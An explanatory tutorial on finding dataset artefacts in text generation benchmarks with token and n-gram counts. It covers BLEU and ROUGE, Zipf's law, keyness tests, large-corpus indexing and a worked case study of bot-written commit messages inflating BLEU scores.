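# Finding dataset artefacts in text generation benchmarks with token and n-gram counts, and what the artefacts do to reported scores

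## What text generation benchmarks measure and how a dataset can mislead them

A text generation benchmark is a standard test for systems that write text, such as translators, summarisers, chatbots and programs that answer questions or describe changes to code. It has a set of inputs, usually a matching set of correct answers written by people, and a rule for scoring a system's answers. Researchers publish their systems' scores, and others compare their own scores with them.

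Each input is a source and each correct answer is a reference. The scoring rule is a metric. Most benchmarks divide their items into a training set, from which a system may learn, and a test set, which developers should keep away from the system until it is time to score it. A benchmark for German-to-English translation might contain this item:

- Source: Gestern saß die Katze auf der Matte.
- Reference: yesterday the cat sat on the mat
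- Output of the system under test: the cat sat on a mat

A bilingual reader would call the output decent, though it omits "yesterday" and changes an article. A metric replaces the reader's judgement with a calculation, and the most popular metrics count the words and word sequences that the output and the reference share.

### Scoring against a reference

A token is the unit of counting, and can be a word, a punctuation mark or a piece of a word. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens, and n-grams overlap. *Extension of Zipf's Law to Word and Character N-grams* (Ha, Sicilia-Garcia and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of "the cat sat on the mat", which contains four trigrams (n-grams of three tokens): "the cat sat", "cat sat on", "sat on the" and "on the mat". Half of these are fragments rather than grammatical phrases, but they still count as n-grams.

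Two metrics built on such counts, BLEU from 2002 and ROUGE from 2004, are the most popular in the field according to Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of evaluation practice. BLEU starts from precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram earns credit at most as many times as the reference contains it, so an output of "the the the the" gains little. With p₁ to p₄ as the precisions for n from 1 to 4, c as the length of the output and r as the length of the reference, the formula is:

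$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & c \le r \end{cases}$$

The second factor is a geometric mean. BP is the brevity penalty, and without it a system could reach high precision by writing only the few words it was sure of. For the cat sentence the counts are:

| n | N-grams in the output | Also in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
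| 1 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

The geometric mean of the four precisions is 0.537. The output has six tokens and the reference has seven, so the brevity penalty is e^(−1/6), or 0.846. The BLEU score is the product of the mean and the penalty, 0.455, which papers usually multiply by 100 and report as 45.5.

If any one of the precisions had been zero, the whole score would have been zero. This happens often with short sentences, so researchers normally add up the counts over the entire test set before they divide. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2018 review in which Reiter found BLEU useful for diagnosing translation systems during development, but advised against using it for other tasks or for single segments of text. The calculation above is therefore only an illustration of how BLEU is computed, not an assessment of the sentence.

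ROUGE is a family of scores. ROUGE-N counts the n-grams of length N that the output shares with the reference, then divides that count by the number of n-grams in the reference to get recall (R) and by the number in the output to get precision (P). Most papers now report F1, which combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). For the cat sentence, ROUGE-1 has five matches, a recall of 5/7 and a precision of 5/6, so F1 is 0.77. ROUGE-2 has three matching bigrams (n-grams of two tokens) and an F1 of 0.55.

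ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that is "the cat sat on … mat", which has five words, so ROUGE-L is also 0.77. Reordering the output as "on a mat the cat sat" leaves ROUGE-1 unchanged but lowers ROUGE-L to 0.46, because the longest common subsequence is then only "the cat sat".

### Why a few n-grams account for much of any corpus

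Of the five words that matched, "the" and "on" would turn up in almost any English text of some length. This is a general fact about language, known as Zipf's law. Rank the words of a corpus from most to least frequent, and the frequency f of the word at rank r is roughly

$$f(r) = \frac{C}{r^{\alpha}}$$

where C depends on the size of the corpus. The exponent α is usually close to 1, and Linders and Louwerse (2022), in *Zipf's law revisited*, put the values seen in language between about 0.6 and 1.5. With α at 1, the second word occurs half as often as the first, the tenth a tenth as often, and the ten-thousandth hardly ever.

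Ha and colleagues counted about 40 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* from 1987 to 1989. "The" occurred 2,057,968 times and "of" 973,650 times, a little under half as often. By their figures, the ten most common words made up about 19% of all the text, although the 1987 articles alone contained more than 114,000 different words. Zipf's law is only approximate, since single words beyond a rank of about 5,000 were rarer than it predicts. A combined ranking of single words and n-grams of every length followed the law down to the lowest frequencies.

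Their most common trigrams are more interesting for anyone auditing a dataset. The top ten included "cents a share", "a year earlier" and "nineteen eighty six". A reader who had never heard of the corpus could guess from these that it was financial news from the late 1980s. The researchers had converted all numbers into words before counting, so the eighteen thousand occurrences of "nineteen eighty six" don't reflect how the newspaper wrote the year.

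Long n-grams almost never repeat. The 1987 articles contained 18.8 million tokens, and 12.5 million different 5-grams occurred in them exactly once. A 5-gram that recurs in hundreds of references therefore needs an explanation, which is sometimes the subject matter, as with "cents a share", and sometimes a template.

A dataset can fit Zipf's law well overall and still contain artefacts. Linders and Louwerse invented a corpus of ten nonsense words with made-up frequencies, and the formula still accounted for 98% of the variance. Only the exponent, at 2.13, looked wrong. To find artefacts, an auditor has to look at the particular n-grams.

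### Dataset artefacts

A dataset artefact is a regularity that can change scores and that comes from how the dataset was made rather than from the task. Four kinds matter for text generation.

The most obvious artefact is repeated wording in the references. For example, a news site adds the same closing line to every summary, or a software tool writes the message that accompanies a code change, and the benchmark's makers collect this text as though a person had written it.

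The habits of the people who wrote the references leave fainter traces. Translators tend to follow the word order of the source language, and workers who have to write hundreds of questions tend to reuse the same few openings. Such a trace is an annotation artefact, whether it comes from the writers' own habits or from the instructions they received.

Other artefacts involve the relation between a source and its reference. A reference may copy whole sentences from the source, so a system can score well by copying too. It may also state facts that the source does not contain, which a system can reproduce only by guessing or by drawing on its training data.

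Finally, test items or close copies of them may appear in the data a system learned from. That data can be the benchmark's own training set or the far larger body of web text used to train a modern language model, where the problem is usually called contamination.

Each kind of artefact requires a different comparison. An auditor finds repeated wording by comparing the references with one another, and writers' habits by comparing one writer's references with another's or with ordinary text. Comparing each reference with its source reveals copying and unsupported content, and comparing the test set with the training data reveals overlap.

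Reading items one at a time is a poor way to find these artefacts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) write in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that people cannot catch artefacts by inspecting individual examples, because the patterns are visible only in aggregate. That is a little too strong for the crudest cases, since anyone who reads fifty summaries in a row will notice if they all end with the same line. Even then, the reader notices the pattern by keeping a rough count across summaries.

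Their own example is much harder to see. It comes from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a system must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. This is a classification task, not generation, but people wrote the sentences, and their habits left patterns in the data. A classifier that saw both sentences was right 88% of the time. One that saw only the second sentence, and so could not compare the two, was still right 70% of the time, while guessing among three labels would be right about a third of the time. When Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the first sentence to this classifier's input, its accuracy rose to 74.6%.

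One of the items that became solvable with this extra word has "The young boy is crying" as its second sentence and "camera" as the added noun. In the training data, boys and girls near a camera tended to be smiling, so crying together with "camera" was associated with the label "contradiction". Nothing is wrong with the sentence itself, so reading it would not reveal the problem, but a table of which words occur with which label could.

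Counting can also miss artefacts that appear only when two texts are compared. The same researchers built a version of SNLI with a code word in each sentence, so that the two words together revealed the label but neither did alone. A test that looked at one sentence at a time could not detect the pattern. Similarly, a list of frequent n-grams in the references cannot show that the references copy their sources.

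### Three effects on results

Suppose a news site ends every summary with "read more on our site", and a benchmark uses those summaries as references. One reference is "storm closes two schools read more on our site". System A has learned little besides the closing line and outputs "minister opens new bridge read more on our site". System B outputs "storm closes two schools".

System A is wrong about everything but scores 44.6 BLEU, about the same as the decent translation of the cat sentence. System B is right but scores only 28.7, because the brevity penalty lowers its score for omitting the boilerplate just as it would for omitting content. The same artefact makes A's score too high and B's too low, so BLEU ranks the false summary above the correct one. ROUGE-1 happens to rank them correctly here, but only by 0.62 to 0.56, which is a small margin between a correct summary and a false one.

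All three effects occur in real benchmarks. Gehrmann and colleagues describe table-to-text datasets whose references contain information that is absent from the tables. Systems that make similar unsupported statements gain points for them, so their scores are too high. They also report that when translation references contain "translationese", the stiff wording typical of translated text, good translations that read more naturally may score too low. This affected both BLEU and BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the tokens and does not need exact matches, so a more flexible metric does not necessarily correct for a flawed reference.

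An artefact can change the ranking only if it affects some systems' scores more than others. If every system gains two points, the order stays the same, but all of them look better than they are. That may be harmless for someone choosing between two systems, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to know whether either is good enough to use. Gehrmann and colleagues complain that evaluation in the field concentrates on comparing systems at the expense of finding out whether they are good enough.

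An artefact that raises some systems' scores more than others' can change their ranking even if the gain is small. In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) found that the five best systems on CNN/Daily Mail, a widely used news summarisation benchmark, differed on average by 0.50 points on ROUGE-1 and 0.18 on ROUGE-2. An optional scoring setting that reduces words to their stems before matching raised a simple baseline's ROUGE-1 score by 1.68 points. The setting is not an artefact, but its effect shows how small those gaps are. An artefact that adds half a point to one leading system's score can decide which system ranks first.

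### Where reference-based scoring is still used

BLEU and ROUGE are still widely used, despite many predictions that they would be abandoned. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) surveyed 110 papers from 2023 and found that these were the two most common metrics, and that more than 60% of the papers using either gave no implementation details.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest recent count of evaluation methods in text generation research. It used language models to extract the methods from conference papers, then analysed 3,334 text generation papers from 2020 to 2025. About 95% used automatic metrics. BLEU appeared in 81.5% of the machine translation papers and was also the most frequent automatic metric in dialogue, where matching one reference makes little sense because a good reply can take so many forms. Researchers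 have mostly added newer metrics to their results tables without dropping the old ones.

The main change is the arrival of judge models, language models prompted to grade text. Yang and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when they overtook human evaluation (43%). Researchers working on dialogue, summarisation and question answering adopted them quickly, while those working on translation hardly used them until 2025. For long texts, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) also found judge models in half of its hand-annotated papers.

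A judge model that is not given the references cannot score boilerplate higher for matching them. It does not protect against test items that the system memorised during training, and it has its own biases. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) lists a preference for longer texts and a sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that researchers may have adopted judge models before establishing that they measure what they should. Yang and colleagues found that only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked a judge model against human ratings, which supports that concern.

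Unlike prose, generated code can be run on a set of tests, so a benchmark can score it without comparing it to a reference. Yang and colleagues left out tasks where running the output can verify it, so their percentages do not describe code generation. Tests do not work for the prose that accompanies code, such as commit messages, but a benchmark can still compare that prose with a reference.

Machine translation papers still report BLEU, but WMT, the field's main annual competition, bases its final ranking on human evaluation. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published a ranking based on automatic metrics. They warned that it might favour systems that use such metrics to choose among their own candidate translations, and said that human evaluation would supersede it. For the following year's competition, WMT (2026)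 planned to have people judge all submitted systems except obviously bad outliers, rather than use automatic scores to eliminate the weak ones.

References are now optional in the companion task, in which participants build automatic metrics. WMT (2026) warned participants that some language pairs would probably have no references, and that any references would be machine translations, either corrected by people or selected and reviewed automatically. A corrected machine translation probably keeps much of the machine's wording, so a system with similar wording would have an advantage under n-gram matching.

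## Preparing the texts and counting

Counting n-grams takes a few lines of code, and errors usually come from the decisions around it, such as where one token ends and the next begins, or whether "Read More" and "read more" are the same phrase. The usual order is to save an untouched copy of the texts, choose a tokeniser, normalise, count, rank the results, and then read the top entries in each list alongside the texts they came from.

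### From raw text to tokens

The untouched copy is needed because every cleaning step removes some detail, and any of that detail may turn out to be the artefact. Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026), in *From Zero to Hero*, built a corpus of 4.4 million Armenian news articles and released the text almost verbatim. They did their matching on a separate "signature view", in which they had removed punctuation, changed every digit to zero and merged variant forms of the same character. An auditor who finds a match in the signature view can then check how it appears in the original.

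A tokeniser cuts text into tokens. The simplest rule is to split at spaces, but this makes "site." and "site" different tokens, and it fails for languages such as Chinese that don't put spaces between words. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a study of ten large text corpora, used the word-boundary rules of the Unicode standard. Language models use subword tokenisers, which keep common words whole and break rare ones into pieces. Whole words are the easiest to read in a list, but explaining a particular BLEU score also requires a count with the tokeniser that produced the score.

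How much text an n-gram covers depends on the tokeniser. Arakelyan and colleagues measured how many tokens different tokenisers produce for an average Armenian word. The one they trained on their own corpus produces 1.48, Gemma 4's produces 4.15 and Llama 3.1's produces 12.22. An 8-gram is therefore more than five words long with the first, about two words with the second and less than one word with the third. Rates per million tokens also depend on the tokeniser, because it changes the total number of tokens. Comparing counts from two tokenisers is one of the most common errors in this kind of work, and running the raw text of both corpora through the same tokeniser avoids it.

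Normalisation removes differences that the auditor considers unimportant. Each option has a cost:

| Step | What it merges | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercasing | "Read more" and "READ MORE" | Headings in capitals; the difference between "US" and "us" |
| Removing punctuation | "site." and "site" | Rows of dashes and bullet marks; most operators in code |
| Collapsing whitespace | Texts that differ only in line breaks | Double spaces left by one source's software; indentation in Python |
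| Changing digits to 0 | "version 1.2" and "version 3.4" | One date or price that recurs in every reference |
| Unicode compatibility form (NFKC) | "fi" as one joined character and as two letters | Superscripts, since "10²" becomes "102" |

Whitespace looks the safest to discard, yet it can be a cue in benchmarks for detecting machine-written text.

Too little normalisation causes the opposite problem. Elazar and colleagues compared two collections of academic papers, S2ORC and peS2o, a cleaned version of S2ORC. An exact comparison found no document in common, because the formatting differed. An easy safeguard is to count twice, once on nearly raw text and once on normalised text, and compare the counts. If replacing every digit with 0 turns a hundred rare n-grams into a single common one, such as "update to version 0.0", the references probably contain a template with a slot for a number.

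### The choice of n

Short n-grams recur by chance, and the shortest useful length depends on the size of the corpus. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) checked which n-grams in passages of human-written Wikipedia text appeared neither in a separate training set of 103 million words nor in the text just before each passage. Only 6% of the bigrams and 31% of the trigrams were new, but by n = 5 most n-grams were.

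Chance matches are longer in a web-sized corpus. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, indexed 360 billion tokens after removing documents that overlapped heavily with their evaluation texts. For each token in those texts, they found the longest run of tokens immediately before it that also occurred in the corpus. The median run was six tokens, and over 90% of runs were at least four. These were subword tokens, so six may be only four or five words. Still, a shared 5-gram is weak evidence of copying when the corpus is that large.

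The Armenian project's model, which had trained partly on maths and science problems translated from English, answered all 50 questions of an Armenian science test correctly. Since a perfect score is suspicious, Arakelyan and colleagues compared every question with the Armenian text of those problems. None of the 50 shared an 8-gram with the training data, but 15 shared at least one 5-gram. At most 5.9% of a question's 5-grams matched, and the median was zero. They attributed the matches to generic scientific phrasing.

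That explanation is convincing for verbatim copying, because a leaked question would share nearly all of its 5-grams with its copy, rather than one in seventeen. An auditor who used n = 5 and flagged every match would have discarded 30% of the test unnecessarily. Neither n-gram length would catch a paraphrase, and the researchers left that check for later. The unadapted model had already answered 43 of the 50 questions correctly, which also makes the perfect score less surprising.

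A search with a large n misses short texts, since a text with fewer than n tokens contains no n-gram of that length. Contamination thresholds have the same limitation. When Arakelyan and colleagues searched three benchmarks for shared 13-grams, only 20% to 53% of the items were long enough to contain a match. A clean result for such a benchmark covers only the longer items, so a report should state how many there were.

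It makes sense to count n-grams of several lengths: one to three tokens for vocabulary and stock openings, five to eight for phrases, and ten or more for boilerplate. A repeated sentence of 20 tokens will then add 16 overlapping 5-grams to the list, all with roughly the same count. To recover the sentence, one can extend any of these n-grams by one token at a time at either end until the count drops sharply. The longest version before the drop is usually the template. The program should process each reference separately, or it will count n-grams that run from one reference into the next.

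### Four statistics for ranking

Suppose a benchmark has 5,000 references of 42 tokens each. Each reference contains 40 trigrams, for a total of 200,000, so a trigram that occurs 60 times has a frequency of 300 per million. If the same trigram occurs 3 times per million in a background corpus (a large body of ordinary text used for comparison), it is 100 times as frequent in the benchmark.

Those 60 occurrences could be a phrase that 60 references contain once each. They could also come from three references that each include a row of 22 dashes, because such a row contains 20 overlapping copies of the trigram "- - -". Document frequency, the number of separate texts in which an n-gram occurs, tells the two cases apart. With the same background rate for both, the statistics are:

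| Statistic | In 60 references, once each | In 3 references, 20 times each | Good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 60 | 60 | Finding candidates quickly |
| Document frequency | 60 | 3 | Separating a habit from a few odd texts |
| Share of references | 1.2% | 0.06% | Seeing how many items could be affected |
| Ratio to background | 100 | 100 | Filtering out ordinary language |

In web corpora, it is easy to mistakenly count one long document many times. Elazar and colleagues found that the longest document in the Pile, a popular training corpus, was an encyclopedia of 28 million tokens. Its page headers alone could put an n-gram at the top of a list ranked by raw count. Document frequency corrects this, but near-duplicate documents can still inflate it. The Wikipedia training set that McCoy and colleagues used has 159 articles about successive years of the Boat Race, an annual rowing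 competition, and one 100-word passage appears 56 times in the set.

### Testing whether a difference is chance

A ratio of 100 means little if it rests on one or two occurrences. The standard check is the log-likelihood ratio, which compares the observed counts with those expected if the n-gram were equally frequent in both corpora. If the background contains 100 million trigrams, the counts for the example are:

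| | This trigram | Other trigrams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 60 | 199,940 | 200,000 |
| Background | 300 | 99,999,700 | 100,000,000 |

With O for the observed count in each of the four inner cells and E for the expected count, the statistic is:

$$G^2 = 2\sum O \ln\frac{O}{E}, \qquad E = \frac{\text{row total} \times \text{column total}}{\text{grand total}}$$

The expected count in the benchmark is 360 × 200,000 / 100,200,000, or 0.72, and the observed count is 60. The sum over all four cells gives a G² of about 423. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. *Modelling Creativity* (2016), which used the test to find words typical of research on creativity, used a threshold of 10.83, the 0.1% level.

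The trigram passes easily, but so do too many others. A trigram that occurs once in this benchmark and never in the background has a G² of 12.4, which exceeds the stricter threshold. There could be tens of thousands of these, given that 31% of the trigrams in the Wikipedia experiment were absent from a corpus about as large as this background. Sorting by ratio makes the problem worse. Analysts often add one to each count to avoid dividing by zero, which gives a trigram like this a ratio of about 1,000, ten times that of the trigram with 60 occurrences. A minimum document frequency, say ten references, removes these rare trigrams better than any significance level does.

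A more serious flaw is that the test treats tokens as if they were drawn independently, although whole documents enter a corpus at once and words cluster inside them. Mildenberger (2023) demonstrated the problem on Irish parliamentary debates in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*. When the debates of 1991–2000 were compared with those of 2001–2010, the test marked about 40% of 193,170 different words as significantly more frequent in one decade at the 5% level. Mildenberger then assigned the 1,844 transcripts to two groups at random, so that no real difference remained. In most of the 100 random splits, the test still marked many more words as significant than the expected 5%. The name "Simon" is a typical example because it may occur dozens of times in one debate and in no other.

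Mildenberger's remedy uses the same shuffling. It reassigns whole documents to the two groups thousands of times, recomputes the statistic each time, and counts how often chance alone produces a value as large as the real one. The p-value from a one-sided test can't go below 1/(N + 1) for N shuffles, so a list of 200,000 n-grams needs a great many shuffles. The method also assumes that the documents in both groups are similar in length and type. It suits comparing one news outlet's summaries with another's, but not comparing 42-token summaries with whole web pages. For the latter, the document frequency and the ratio together are more trustworthy than a p-value.

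### Counting in very large corpora

The benchmark is small enough to count exactly on a laptop. Background corpora and training data are often too large for this, because the table of distinct n-grams doesn't fit in memory. *The Pile* (2021) reports 40.2 billion different 13-grams in its sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

One solution is a hash table of fixed size. A hash function converts each n-gram into a number, and the program adds one to the counter at that position without storing the n-gram. If two n-grams land on the same counter, their counts add up, so this error can only make counts too high. Recounting the top few thousand n-grams exactly in a second pass removes the error from their counts. Elazar and colleagues used a hash table to count C4, a web corpus of 154 billion tokens, on a machine with 224 processors. Finding the most common single tokens took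 nine minutes and cost about $1.40, while finding the most common 10-grams took almost nine hours and cost $83. The table seems to have filled up in one of their other estimates, which puts the number of unique tokens in a corpus of source code at 4,294,966,820, just 476 short of 2³².

A hash table has to be refilled for every new n. A suffix array avoids this by sorting every position in the corpus according to the text that starts there. For "the cat sat on the mat" the sorted list is:

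| Starting position | Text from there on |
|---|---|
| 2 | cat sat on the mat |
| 6 | mat |
| 4 | on the mat |
| 3 | sat on the mat |
| 1 | the cat sat on the mat |
| 5 | the mat |

All occurrences of an n-gram are now in adjacent rows. To count "the", a program finds the first and last rows that begin with it, here the fifth and sixth, and gets two. It finds them by repeatedly halving the range of rows it searches. This takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens and works for an n-gram of any length. The index stores only the column of positions and the original text.

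Infini-gram, the search engine that Liu and colleagues built on this principle, needs 7 bytes of disk space per token. They indexed 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days, using 10 terabytes, and a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. A plain table of 5-grams for the same corpus would take 28 terabytes and could not count longer n-grams.

Later systems have improved on different parts of this. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine, and estimate that 75 machines would take 19 hours. However, a count takes between 0.4 seconds for a short phrase and 25 seconds for a very long one. Their index works on raw bytes, so there is no tokeniser to match. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) made exact lookups about 33 times faster than infini-gram's,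 but its index takes up 21.6 terabytes for 1.4 trillion tokens. *Cascade* (Khan and Pandey, 2026) builds an index the fastest, and indexed C4 in 23 minutes on a server with a single graphics processor. Build speed matters because a new corpus or a new tokeniser requires a new index.

Most auditors don't need to build their own index. The documentation for infini-gram's *API Endpoint* lists a free public index of 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. Its example query, which searches another corpus for "University of Washington", returns 2,349,754 occurrences and the tokens the phrase was split into. These tokens are worth checking because each begins with a mark for the preceding space, so the same phrase directly after an opening bracket may be split differently and not be counted.

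Such a search also matches only the exact text. In *InfiniSearch*, Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) had to search for "vicarious" and "Vicarious" separately, and used a language model to suggest synonyms. SoftMatcha 2 can instead find phrases with similar words, or with words added or left out. It gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of 0.62, where 1 is identical, so its results are candidate matches for a person to read and shouldn't go into a frequency table.

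### Reading the lists in context

The most frequent n-grams in a corpus are usually uninformative. In C4, the most common 10-grams that Elazar and colleagues found include runs of ten question marks, which occur 9 million times, and runs of ten full stops and ten dashes. The most common 13-gram in *The Pile* is a row of dashes, with 11 million occurrences. Entries further down include broken web formatting and "select the forum that you want to visit from the selection below", which occurs around 180,000 times. Stripping out the punctuation before counting can hide an artefact, because a row of dashes in a set of references may have been left by one source's software.

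For each candidate, an auditor should take twenty or thirty random occurrences from the untouched copy, with the text on both sides, and note each one's position in the reference and its source or writer. A phrase that always comes at the end of the reference, and only in texts from one website, is probably boilerplate. Corpus software can help. *Svarna* (2026), a workbench for modern Greek, combines lists of frequent bigrams and trigrams with a plot of where a term occurs across a sample of matches.

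The most common mistake at this stage is to treat topic words as artefacts. "Cents a share" will have a very high ratio in any set of financial summaries if the background is general web text. A background from the same field lowers the ratio. For news, *Infini-News* (2026) offers a separate index for each year of a collection of 1.36 billion articles, so an auditor can also match the period and avoid mistaking phrases about that year's events for the writers' habits. But the background shouldn't include the website that supplied the references, or the site's boilerplate will be common in both corpora and its ratio will fall too.

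When the counts aren't enough to decide, it helps to ask whether a competent writer who had seen only the source, and never the dataset, would have produced the phrase. Such a writer would produce "cents a share" but not "read more on our site". Less obvious cases include "T - Shirt" and "for sale in", which Elazar and colleagues found among the most common trigrams in LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions from the web. About 6% of the captions came from the servers of Shopify, which hosts online shops. Someone describing a photo of a T-shirt would use the word "T-shirt", but would have no reason to add that it was for sale.

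## Templates and automatic text repeated in the references

After finding a suspicious phrase, an auditor then counts the references it accounts for. Searching for the phrase itself often gives too low a number, because automatic text usually comes from a template, which is fixed wording with slots for a file name, a date or a version number. Each new value in a slot produces new n-grams, so the n-grams from one template are spread over many entries in the frequency list.

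The best-documented case is commit message generation. A commit message is the short note a programmer attaches when saving a change to a project in Git, the most common version control system. Git can display the change as a diff, a list of the lines added and removed. Commit message benchmarks use the diff as the source and the programmer's message as the reference.

### From a frequent n-gram to a pattern

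Two lowercased references from such a benchmark look like this:

- ignore update ' modules / apps / foundation / portal / .
- ignore update ' modules / apps / foundation / login / .

A trigram count of the whole set would list "ignore update '", "update ' modules" and "/ apps /" separately. As the auditor extends "ignore update" to the right, the count stays high until the folder names start to differ, which is where the slot begins. The auditor replaces the slot with a wildcard and writes the result as a regular expression, a search pattern that a program can test against every reference. Here the expression could be `^ignore update ' .+`, where `^` marks the start of the message and `.+` stands for any text. The share of references the template covers is the number that match divided by the total.

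Two checks make that share more reliable. The first is reading a sample of the matches, since a pattern may be too loose. Without the quotation mark, this one would also match "ignore update events from closed windows", which a programmer could easily have written. The second is deleting the matching references and counting again, because a very common template can push smaller ones far down the list. A reference that matches more than one pattern should count only once in the total.

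Dong, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Learning-based Commit Message Generation*, automated the first half of this work. They used an algorithm that finds frequent subsequences (words that recur in the same order, with gaps allowed) and discards any contained in a longer one. It produced 28 raw patterns, which two of the researchers merged by hand into four general ones. For example, "Fix typo in …", "Fix bug in …" and "Fix npe in …" became "Fix … in …".

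Each merge of templates increases the share of references covered but weakens the evidence that a machine wrote them. A person is unlikely to type "ignore update ' modules / apps" as a summary of their work, but could easily write one of the form "Fix … in …".

### One bot in a thousand projects

The benchmark that contained the "ignore update" messages comes from Jiang, Armaly and McMillan (2017), in *Automatically Generating Commit Messages from Diffs using Neural Machine Translation*. They started with 2 million commits from the 1,000 most-starred Java projects on GitHub. They kept the first sentence of each message and removed merges, rollbacks and very large diffs. Then they discarded diffs of more than 100 tokens and messages of more than 30, which left 75,000 commits. Finally, they kept only messages that began with a verb and its direct object, such as "delete a method", because many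 of the others were badly written. This left 32,000 commits. They randomly chose 3,000 for testing and 3,000 for validation, and trained on the rest.

Their system used a neural translation model, of the kind then used for human languages, to turn diffs into commit messages. It scored 31.92 BLEU, while an older statistical translation system scored 3.63. Programmers and doctoral students also rated 983 of its messages for similarity to the reference, from 0 (nothing in common) to 7 (identical in meaning). The two most common ratings were 0, given to 248 messages, and 7, given to 234.

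Liu, Xia and colleagues (2018) examined why the system did so well in *Neural-machine-translation-based commit message generation*. Two people rated 200 of its outputs on the same scale and judged 71 to be good, with a rating of 6 or 7. For 70 of those 71, the researchers found a nearly identical message in the training set, attached to a similar diff.

The researchers also noticed that 37% of the good outputs had references that were hardly worth predicting. Some were "ignore update" messages generated by liferay-continuous-integration, a program that commits routine updates to one of the thousand projects. The researchers called these bot messages. Others, which they called trivial messages, were written by people but added nothing to the name of the changed file. They wrote patterns to match both kinds, and those for trivial messages included "update changelog", "update readme", "bump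 version" and "update submodule".

| | Bot messages | Trivial messages | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 12.6% | 3.1% | 15.6% |
| Validation set | 13.4% | 2.9% | 16.3% |
| Test set | 12.8% | 3.2% | 16.0% |

Liu and colleagues found the template by reading outputs that had scored well, and only then measured how common it was. A frequency list would probably have revealed the bot sooner, because one trigram opens about 3,300 of the 26,000 training references. It would have been less helpful for finding the trivial messages, which are short, varied and much rarer.

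The reasons for removing the two groups also differ. No programmer who had seen only the diff would write "ignore update" followed by a file path cut off at a full stop. The path ended in ".gitrepo", and the step that kept only the first sentence evidently treated the dot as the end of a sentence. But a programmer might well write "update readme", so a system that produces it has arguably given a correct answer. Liu and colleagues object that a simple script could produce such messages, and that there is little sense in training or testing a learned model on them. That is a judgement about what the benchmark should measure, and an auditor should report it separately from the count of automatic text.

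The filters designed to improve the data probably made the problem worse. They kept fewer than 2% of the commits, but the bot's messages were short, regular and apparently close enough to "verb plus object" to pass. Pavel and Rebedea (2021), in *A Sketch-Based Neural Model for Generating Commit Messages from Diffs*, sorted the training items, which were drawn from a thousand Java projects, by the type of file changed. They counted 4,186 changes to Java source files and 3,297 to one project's .gitrepo files, the kind the bot updates.

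### What the n-gram precisions reveal

Liu and colleagues deleted every commit that matched their patterns from all three sets, retrained the model and tested it again. BLEU fell from 31.92 to 14.19, a drop of 55.5%. Of the four precisions behind the two scores, p₁ fell by only 35%, but p₄ fell by 67%. The table adds Jiang and colleagues' own results for diffs of different lengths, all from the original test set:

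| Test items | BLEU | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p₄ / p₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 31.92 | 38.1 | 31.1 | 29.5 | 29.7 | 0.78 |
| Cleaned dataset, retrained model | 14.19 | 24.8 | 14.6 | 11.4 | 9.9 | 0.40 |
| Diffs of up to 25 tokens | 6.46 | 18.6 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 0.17 |
| Diffs of 26 to 50 tokens | 9.31 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 0.19 |
| Diffs of 51 to 75 tokens | 12.67 | 24.8 | 14.1 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 0.31 |
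| Diffs of more than 75 tokens | 43.33 | 47.1 | 42.3 | 41.7 | 42.3 | 0.90 |

The first two scores are easy to check. The system's outputs on the original test set had 24,344 tokens in total and the references had 22,872, so there is no brevity penalty, and BLEU is just the geometric mean:

$$(38.1 \times 31.1 \times 29.5 \times 29.7)^{1/4} = 31.92$$

$$(24.8 \times 14.6 \times 11.4 \times 9.9)^{1/4} = 14.22$$

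Rounding in the published precisions is enough to explain the gap between 14.22 and the reported 14.19.

N-gram precision normally falls steeply as n grows, because one wrong token in the middle of a sentence spoils one unigram but up to four 4-grams. An output that is roughly right therefore matches many single words but few long sequences. Precision follows this pattern on the cleaned dataset. On the original dataset, it drops slightly from unigrams to bigrams and then barely changes, with p₄ slightly higher than p₃.

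A mixture of perfect and useless outputs produces such a profile. For example, two of ten outputs might each reproduce a 12-token reference exactly, while the other eight have 6 tokens each and match nothing. The two copies then supply 24 of the 72 unigrams and 18 of the 42 4-grams, so p₁ is 33% and p₄ is 43%. Precision rises with n because the outputs that match nothing are shorter, so they lose a larger share of their n-grams each time n increases. In real data this rise offsets the usual fall in precision, so the profile is nearly flat.

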